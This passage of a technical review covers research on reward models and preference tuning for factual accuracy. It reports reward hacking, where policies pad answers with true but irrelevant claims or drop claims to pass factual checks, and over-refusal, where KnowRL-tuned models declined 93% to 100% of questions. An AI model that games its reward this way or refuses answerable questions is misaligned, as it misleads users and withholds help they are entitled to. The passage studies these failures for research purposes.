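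The 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for the earlier Skywork model of the same size and 73.8 for the best earlier open model listed, a 70-billion-parameter model. It beat the earlier Skywork model by less than a point on the original RewardBench (93.7 against 93.1), but by about 18 points on RM-Bench (82.6 against 64.7), which tests whether a model favours content over style. It also had more training data, different labels and a newer underlying language model, so these scores do not show how much the retrieval rule helped.

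The rule can only find weaknesses that the gold set exposes, and can only retrieve pairs that someone has already published. If the gold set contains no tax questions, no tax error will trigger a search. When a tax error does trigger one but the pool has no tax questions, the search will return the nearest substitute, perhaps questions about household budgets. The second stage keeps a pair without relabelling it if the reward model is confident enough about it. A label that favours a polished, false answer could therefore survive if the reward model confidently makes the same mistake.

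Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate new failures with a method called REFORM, which searches in two ways. The first starts from a policy trained to give good answers and builds a reply word by word, choosing among likely next words those that lower the reward. This should produce good answers with undeserved low scores. The second starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses words that raise the reward, which should produce bad answers with undeserved high scores. Reward models normally score complete answers, so scoring unfinished ones during the search is an approximation.

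They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They then paired the misranked variants with the original answers, added these pairs to the training set, and retrained the reward model. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

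The retrained models did better on average when the test answers contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety collection. With 512 test pairs in each, the drops are about three and nine pairs, so they could be due to chance. Policies tuned with the new reward models gave slightly less harmful answers and stayed about as readable.

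REFORM depends on a policy whose answers are reliably good or bad. This is a reasonable assumption for harmlessness, where a well-trained policy usually refuses dangerous requests. It is much less reasonable for tax questions, because a policy trained to be helpful may still state the wrong allowance, and REFORM would then add that answer to the data as the preferred one. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers REFORM finds, which would be essential for a factual task.

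### Choosing which answers to compare

After choosing prompts, a developer may have dozens of answers to each but only enough money to label one pair per prompt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for picking that pair. They had 30 open language models answer about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks predicted each answer's reward and estimated how uncertain that prediction was, the rule being tested chose two answers, and a large language model judged them. The team retrained the ensemble after each batch.

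One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Another, DTS, aims to pair two promising answers. The researchers' own rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, aim to select pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between an optimistic estimate for one answer and a pessimistic estimate for the other. DRTS draws plausible scores at random, then pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another. A simpler rule always pairs answers from a large and a tiny Qwen model.

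They used each resulting dataset to tune the same 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points. TruthfulQA, one of the four policy tests, contains questions that many people answer with a misconception.

| Rule | Policy, four tests | Policy, TruthfulQA | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
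|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +5.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +1.8 | +29.7 |
| DTS | +2.3 | +1.3 | +22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +13.7 | +33.9 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +14.3 | +31.2 |
| Large Qwen against tiny Qwen | +13.7 | +13.0 | +10.0 |

For the reward model, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random, with any difference falling within the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. For the policy, it was worse. DeltaUCB and DRTS worked well for both. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones, though the reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset. About half of the average gain with DRTS came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general preference, but the TruthfulQA scores suggest that truthfulness improved too.

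A large gap in quality can still produce the first kind of pair in the four-way design, where the better answer is both more accurate and more polished. This may explain the last row of the table. If a large model's answer is always preferred to a tiny model's, then accuracy, polish and the large model's own style all favour the same answer, and a reward model can rank the training pairs correctly using any of the three. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of diversity in those pairs, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it. A developer repairing a gap in accuracy could use their rules to look for answers that are similar in style but differ greatly in accuracy.

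The medical experiments of Zhang and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about strong answers from other models. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of answer pairs, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair, and used each reward model to tune the same policy.

| Source of answers | Wins against a stronger model | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
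| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both, with twice as many pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |

GPT-4.1 also judged which answers won. Doubling the data made the policy's answers more appealing to GPT-4.1 but didn't improve the medical score. The researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model to favour superficial features. They also note that the Skywork project succeeded with answers from other models by using millions of pairs, which few specialist fields have.

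### Correcting labels that favour false answers

Sometimes the useful pairs already exist but have the wrong label. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, describe F-DPO, which corrects such labels before direct preference optimisation. They had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer in the older Skywork collection as factual or false, then swapped the labels whenever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one factual. They also had a language model insert errors into accurate answers while keeping the text fluent, to create pairs that are similar in style but differ in accuracy.

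The final 45,000 pairs include 20,000 in which only the preferred answer is factual, 15,000 in which both answers are factual, and 10,000 in which both are false. The original preference decides the last two groups, so tuning can still learn about helpfulness and style from them. For the first group, F-DPO changes the loss to

−log σ(β · (m − λ)),

where m measures how much tuning has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. In ordinary training λ is 0. Chaduvula and colleagues set it to 100, so these pairs keep producing large updates long after ordinary training would have mostly finished with them.

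The next table shows how often five models gave answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Labels swapped only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

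Ordinary tuning made four of these five models less factual by this measure. Swapping labels helped all five, and changing the loss brought large further gains in all but Gemma. A smaller Gemma model (2 billion parameters) did worse with F-DPO than before tuning (11.6% against 9.8%), but better than with ordinary tuning (14.2%).

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the same factual error could affect both without lowering the score. Its factuality scores also depended on more than truth. The labelling instructions counted vagueness and missing facts as faults, which mixes completeness with precision. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request about breaking into encrypted messages, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to a refusal.

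TruthfulQA is a better check because it has its own answer key. The 14-billion-parameter model chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after ordinary tuning and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval's everyday prompts, F-DPO changed factuality little for most models, which already made few errors there, but Qwen3's error rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Correcting labels therefore seems to improve truthfulness, but by less than the first results suggest.

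### What the loop can miss

Most of these researchers tuned policies as well as testing reward models, but only some measured anything close to factual accuracy.

| Work | Main test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Reward-model benchmarks, with strong downstream results also reported | Preference, correctness, safety and style |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Reward models and tuned policies | Harmfulness, readability and variety |
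| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward models and tuned policies | Maths, instructions, truthfulness and general preference |
| Lu, Shen and colleagues | Tuned policies | GPT-4's ratings of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tuned policies | GPT-4.1's preferences and expert criteria in medicine and finance |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Tuned policies, without a separate reward model | GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores and TruthfulQA |

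None of these experiments withheld a task from the preference data and then ran the whole loop to restore factual precision on that task. The case for combining the steps relies on separate evidence for each step.

A developer who collects data only where an ensemble disagrees will miss the errors that its members share. The networks in ActiveUltraFeedback's ensemble can easily share errors, because they all work from the same fixed representation. ActiveUltraFeedback also takes its prompts as given and leaves choosing them to future work, so it cannot collect labels for a task that its prompts don't cover.

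Automated labellers can also favour polish and completeness over accuracy. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback rates truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher average wins. An answer rated 3, 5, 4 and 5 would beat one rated 5, 4, 4 and 3, although it is less truthful. Developers trying to improve accuracy should compare answers on accuracy first and use the other ratings only to break ties. Experts should also check a sample of the labels against source documents, even where several language models agree.

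Repairing known failures can leave others untouched or create new ones. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search cannot generate every possible failure. Coman and colleagues' reward models for grounded answering got worse at judging whether summaries were complete. To look for such failures, developers can reserve part of the labelling budget for prompts drawn at random from everything users ask. If an unknown fault spoils the answers to 2% of prompts, checking the answers to 150 random prompts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer. A single bad answer doesn't establish a pattern, but the developer can sample that kind of task more heavily in the next round.

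## What protects accuracy where the reward model still cannot judge it?

Collecting preference pairs takes time and money, and for some tasks a developer can't find enough labellers who know the right answers. If the policy has to be tuned anyway, the developer can make the reward model more cautious about unfamiliar answers, add a separate factual check to the reward, or penalise whatever surface feature the reward model scores too highly. Researchers have tried all three, and each can fail in a different way.

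### Giving unfamiliar answers low scores

A reward model can overrate unfamiliar answers for a reason unrelated to polish. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model in fine-tuning learns real distinctions only where it already has the relevant knowledge. For other examples, it learns a single best guess that keeps its average loss low. In a reward model, that guess is the typical score of the training answers it couldn't check. If the data contain many accurate biographies of obscure people, written by a stronger model, a reward model that knows nothing about these people can still learn that such biographies tend to score well. It will then give a high score to a biography full of invented dates.

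Kang and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer was correct (1) or incorrect (0). For both versions, half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The training answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct for the first version and all incorrect for the second. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the first version's predictions came to 1 and the second's to 0, whether or not the answer was right.

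A reward model does more harm by overrating unfamiliar claims than by underrating them. For long answers, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for every true claim and subtracted 3 for every false one. With a perfect scorer, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected reward by 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 60%. If the scorer accepts every unfamiliar claim, each invented one adds 2 points. If it rejects them all, each one subtracts 3 points, so the policy learns to leave them out, including some that are true.

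To make a reward model cautious in this way, they changed where its training answers came from. They generated biographies and plot summaries with Llama 2 7B, labelled them with an automatic fact checker, and used the results to train a reward model built on the same Llama 2. The reward model therefore had the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the answers. Where that knowledge was missing, the answers were mostly made up, so the unfamiliar examples had low scores. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. The table gives the share of true facts in each policy's answers.

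| Policy | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Then tuned with the ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then tuned with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward-tuned policies produced about the same number of true claims, but the one tuned with the cautious reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy tuned with the cautious reward model answered only that it is a series of short films featuring puppets.

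Some of the gain may instead have come from training the cautious reward model on answers much like those it later scored, whereas GPT-3.5's answers came from a different model. However, the ordinary reward model overrated answers more as their subjects became less familiar, which supports Kang and colleagues' explanation. The same checker labelled the training answers and graded the final ones, so its mistakes could have affected both.

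A more basic limit is that the experiment's "unfamiliar" cases were obscure people or films within tasks that the reward model's data covered. The experiment doesn't show how a reward model trained on biographies would score answers about income tax, and training a cautious one for tax would require fact-checked tax answers. The cautious model worked because it scored vague answers above detailed, invented ones. Lowering every score for tax prompts by the same amount wouldn't help, because tuning responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt.

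### How sure should a policy be before it answers?

A cautious reward can also teach a policy to decline too often. If a correct answer earns c points, a wrong one loses w and a refusal earns a, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds

(a + w) / (c + w).

Kang and colleagues tuned models on short questions, giving 2 points for a correct answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. When a refusal scored 0, answering was better on average only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the models increasingly declined unfamiliar questions. When a refusal lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right made answering better, and the models guessed.

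KnowRL, a method from 2026, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so a policy should decline unless it is at least two-thirds sure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports four training runs with this method in which the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth run, with gentler settings and a round of ordinary fine-tuning first, kept refusals near 0.2%, so the outcome depended on more than the point values.

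Accuracy figures can hide such a collapse. Amatya and colleagues tested the model KnowRL's developers released on 500 hard factual questions from SimpleQA. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published improvement, but this measure leaves out refusals. The share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Adding a factual check to the reward

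Instead of relying on a reward model for facts, a developer can check the facts during tuning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with VeriScore, a program that uses language models to split an answer into claims and compare each with web search results. Their reward for a properly formatted answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the untuned model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

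Chen and colleagues added the other terms because a reward for precision alone encourages short answers. A policy can reach perfect precision by stating only the one fact it is most likely to get right. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The fine-tuning also trained the model to write out its reasoning first, which may have contributed.

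The 1 in the denominator counters this tendency, because a single true claim earns 0.50 and ten earn 0.91. In the reinforcement-learning runs, tuning on the precision term alone therefore did not shorten the answers. It produced more supported claims, but GPT-4o, the judge in the final evaluation, rated the answers less favourably. The table gives averages over six tests.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the untuned model |
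|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The most precise policy was also the least preferred, because it padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term solved most of this problem but lowered precision by one or two points. For their main model, Chen and colleagues kept the precision and relevance terms and dropped the detail term.

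VeriScore also produced the precision figures in the table, and nobody checked the answers by hand, so the policy may partly have learned what VeriScore accepts. Such checking also requires a lot of computation. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, but needed 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

### Rewarding the facts that matter

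Counting true claims doesn't show whether an answer contains the ones the reader needs. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each question a rubric of required and optional points. Two language models drafted each rubric and a third merged the drafts. The coverage score, C, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. An answer that covers all of them can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points.

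Their factual check, G, is 1 if every factual sentence is supported by a supplied document or general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. They combined the two scores in several ways and used each combination to tune Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 prompts. In the table, F is a count of supported sentences and W is a relevance judgement, both like those of Chen and colleagues. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new information in its prompt. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to that of a fixed rival.

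| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| G + 0.1 · log(1 + F) + 0.1 · W | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 · G + 0.5 · C | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
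| C | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

The factual check alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers became shorter and covered less. This is because an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported, so the easiest way to pass is to leave claims out. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time, one with ten claims 60% and one with twenty only 36%.

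A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, changed more. With the factual check alone, its share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, but its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and its CL-bench score fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. In early runs its answers shrank within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for very short ones.

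The coverage reward appears to have the opposite fault, since fewer than 10% of the resulting Qwen answers were fully supported. But the larger number of claims per answer could explain this without individual claims having become less reliable. If each of the untuned model's 16 claims had an independent 91% chance of support, about 21% of its answers would be fully supported, which matches the observed rate. At the same 91% chance, only 3% of answers with the tuned model's 36 claims would be fully supported, whereas 9.7% were. This calculation is rough, because it treats claims as independent and combines four different tests. Still, Wang and colleagues report that the support rate of individual claims changed much less than the other measures.

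Only the reward that combined all three scores improved support, CL-bench and creative writing over the untuned model in both model families. A single unsupported sentence still lowers this reward sharply. Without the relevance term, an answer that covers three of four required points scores 0.74 if everything in it has support and 0.24 if one sentence doesn't. A fully supported answer that covers only one point scores 0.58. Unlike with the strict check, a policy can always gain something by covering more. The improvements on the two unfamiliar tasks were modest, though, and CL-bench rose by only one percentage point for Qwen.

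None of the rewards gave the tuned Qwen models knowledge they lacked. When the models wrote biographies without documents, fewer than 1% of their answers were fully supported, whichever reward was used. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the underlying model knows about the people.

### An independent comparison

Researchers usually test a new method for improving factual accuracy on their own choice of model, data and checker, so the published gains are hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues used five such methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and tested the results in the same way. The methods included KnowRL, from Chen and colleagues, and FLAME, which Lin and colleagues had used to make a model more factual without an apparent loss of helpfulness.

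| Method | Precision, biographies | Supported claims per biography | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

No method clearly improved on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because it answered requests for biographies in about three words. The researchers attribute this brevity mainly to its training examples, which were short quiz answers. Chen and colleagues' method had one small but statistically significant gain, of 1.7 points, on a score that combines the precision and number of relevant claims in biographies.

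The comparison is good reason for caution about published gains, but it does not refute the methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, mostly with less computing power than its developers had used, and updated only a small set of added weights. They trained Chen and colleagues' method for about a tenth of its original steps, too few to be a strong test of the 23-point gain in precision that Chen and colleagues reported.

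The re-test of FLAME was closer to the original, using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the procedure with substitutes and a newer judge. The first three columns show factual precision, and the last shows how often the judge preferred each version to the one tuned for helpfulness alone.

| Version | Biographies | Chat questions | FAVA | Preferred |
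|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.9% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| Then tuned for helpfulness alone | 51.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% | – |
| Fact-aware fine-tuning | 54.6% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 19.3% |
| Then tuned for helpfulness and facts (FLAME) | 54.2% | 46.2% | 50.9% | 37.7% |

Tuning for helpfulness alone lowered precision on biographies by 2.3 points, almost exactly the loss that Lin and colleagues found. FLAME mostly avoided this loss and finished 2.6 points ahead, compared with 5.6 in the original study. But the judge preferred FLAME's answers in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the published results. The substitute reward models may be the cause, but on this evidence the extra accuracy came with some loss of helpfulness.

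Amatya and colleagues also found that true but irrelevant claims raised the reward devised by Chen and colleagues. In a run without the relevance term, the model responded to a request for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, by saying it had no information about him, then explaining what garden designers do and naming some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for precision. It would have scored 0 for relevance, but the relevance term can add at most 0.1 to the reward. An answer that only admitted ignorance would score 0 for precision because it would contain no claims to check, so the digression earns a much higher reward.

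This shows that the reward has a loophole, but not that the model learned to exploit it during training. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained irrelevant claims, compared with 36% to 46% across the methods that gave long answers. The training run was short, so the model may not have had time to learn to exploit the loophole. In Chen and colleagues' longer experiments, irrelevant facts did become a problem when the reward lacked the relevance term.

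The checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A policy tuned on VeriScore would therefore lose points for some true claims, probably most often on obscure subjects where a search finds little. The choice of evidence matters even more. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered precision by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked.

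### Penalising a surface feature

If a reward model overvalues long answers, the cheapest remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They tuned the policy on

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model writes. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. Without a penalty, accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at the level of the starting model. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

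| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming more confident. The chance that it expressed more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean that its confidence carried no information. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so the policy had probably not lost the knowledge.

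Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging takes up words, so a length penalty discourages it and leaves answers that sound more certain. The runs without a penalty show that the penalty caused the changes, but not that the extra confidence caused the errors. A rise of 0.04 in confidence seems small beside a fall of 15 percentage points in accuracy. The policy may also have stopped working through the problem before answering. The largest penalty was fairly strong, since cutting 34 tokens was worth 2.7 points of reward, and a milder one might do less damage.

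### Why a fixed test set cannot show whether a bias has moved

A developer would normally check such a correction on a fixed set of answers, to see whether the reward model still favours long ones. But a policy in training writes new answers, and the effect of the correction depends on why the policy's longer answers are long.

Suppose a reward model gives half a point for extra length and half a point for a confident tone, and one policy's longer answers are longer because they hedge, with phrases such as "I may be misremembering, but". A hedged answer earns only the length bonus and its blunt version earns only the tone bonus, so they tie and tuning favours neither. Once the developer removes the length bonus, the blunt version leads by half a point, so tuning now favours the confident tone. With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of the blunt version over the hedged one by 2.7.

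A second policy makes some answers longer by repeating itself, in the same confident tone throughout. Here the same correction removes only the reward for repetition, so it does eliminate the bias. The test result is the same in both cases because the developer used the same reward model, correction and test set. The outcomes differ because the policies write differently, and the test set contains no information about how they write.

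Lamparth and colleagues prove this point more generally. They construct four starting models that have identical scores on any measure calculated from the fixed test set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. Tuning on the corrected reward has a different result for each model: quality improves without a new bias, quality improves but a new bias appears, a new bias appears without any improvement, or quality falls because the correction went too far.

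To find out whether a corrected reward improves answers or only shifts the bias to another surface feature, a developer needs to tune one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compare their answers. In principle, it is enough to measure the change in true quality and in every other surface feature that might have replaced the original one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling or a short tuning run is enough for the comparison. The test can rule out only the features it measures, and averages can miss a change that makes a few answers much worse.

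They also tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Over all answers to a set of chat prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But tuning compares answers to the same prompt, and on that comparison the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the new correlation with length was stronger than the old one. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with the measurements needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

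### When to use a verifier or leave a task out

Developers don't need a reward model to judge answers they can check easily and reliably, which is why the Nemotron-Cascade researchers left mathematics out of their preference tuning. The check still has to test what matters, and the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task did not.

Long factual answers have no such check, but an imperfect one can still help. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and a checker judges 80% of answers correctly and gives one point to each answer it accepts. If the checker's mistakes are random and β is 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives an accuracy of 80% after tuning. Systematic mistakes, such as accepting anything that sounds plausible, are the danger. Checking claims against evidence therefore makes most sense where the documents contain the relevant facts, as with leases, product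 pages and official tax guidance. The reward also needs to count coverage of the question and give enough credit for a justified refusal, or the policy may learn to say very little or to digress.

If correcting a fact in an answer doesn't reliably raise the answer's score and no adequate check exists, the safest choice is to leave the task's prompts out of tuning. Preference pairs for the task are still worth keeping if their labels are reliable, but they should be left out too if the labellers can't judge the facts either.

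There is little direct evidence for leaving tasks out of tuning, so this advice rests mainly on how tuning works. Tuning may also change the policy's answers on a task that was left out. Lamparth and colleagues tuned their policy on UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts, and the damage appeared on a separate trivia test. A developer who excludes income tax from tuning should therefore still check the facts in the policy's tax answers before and after tuning.
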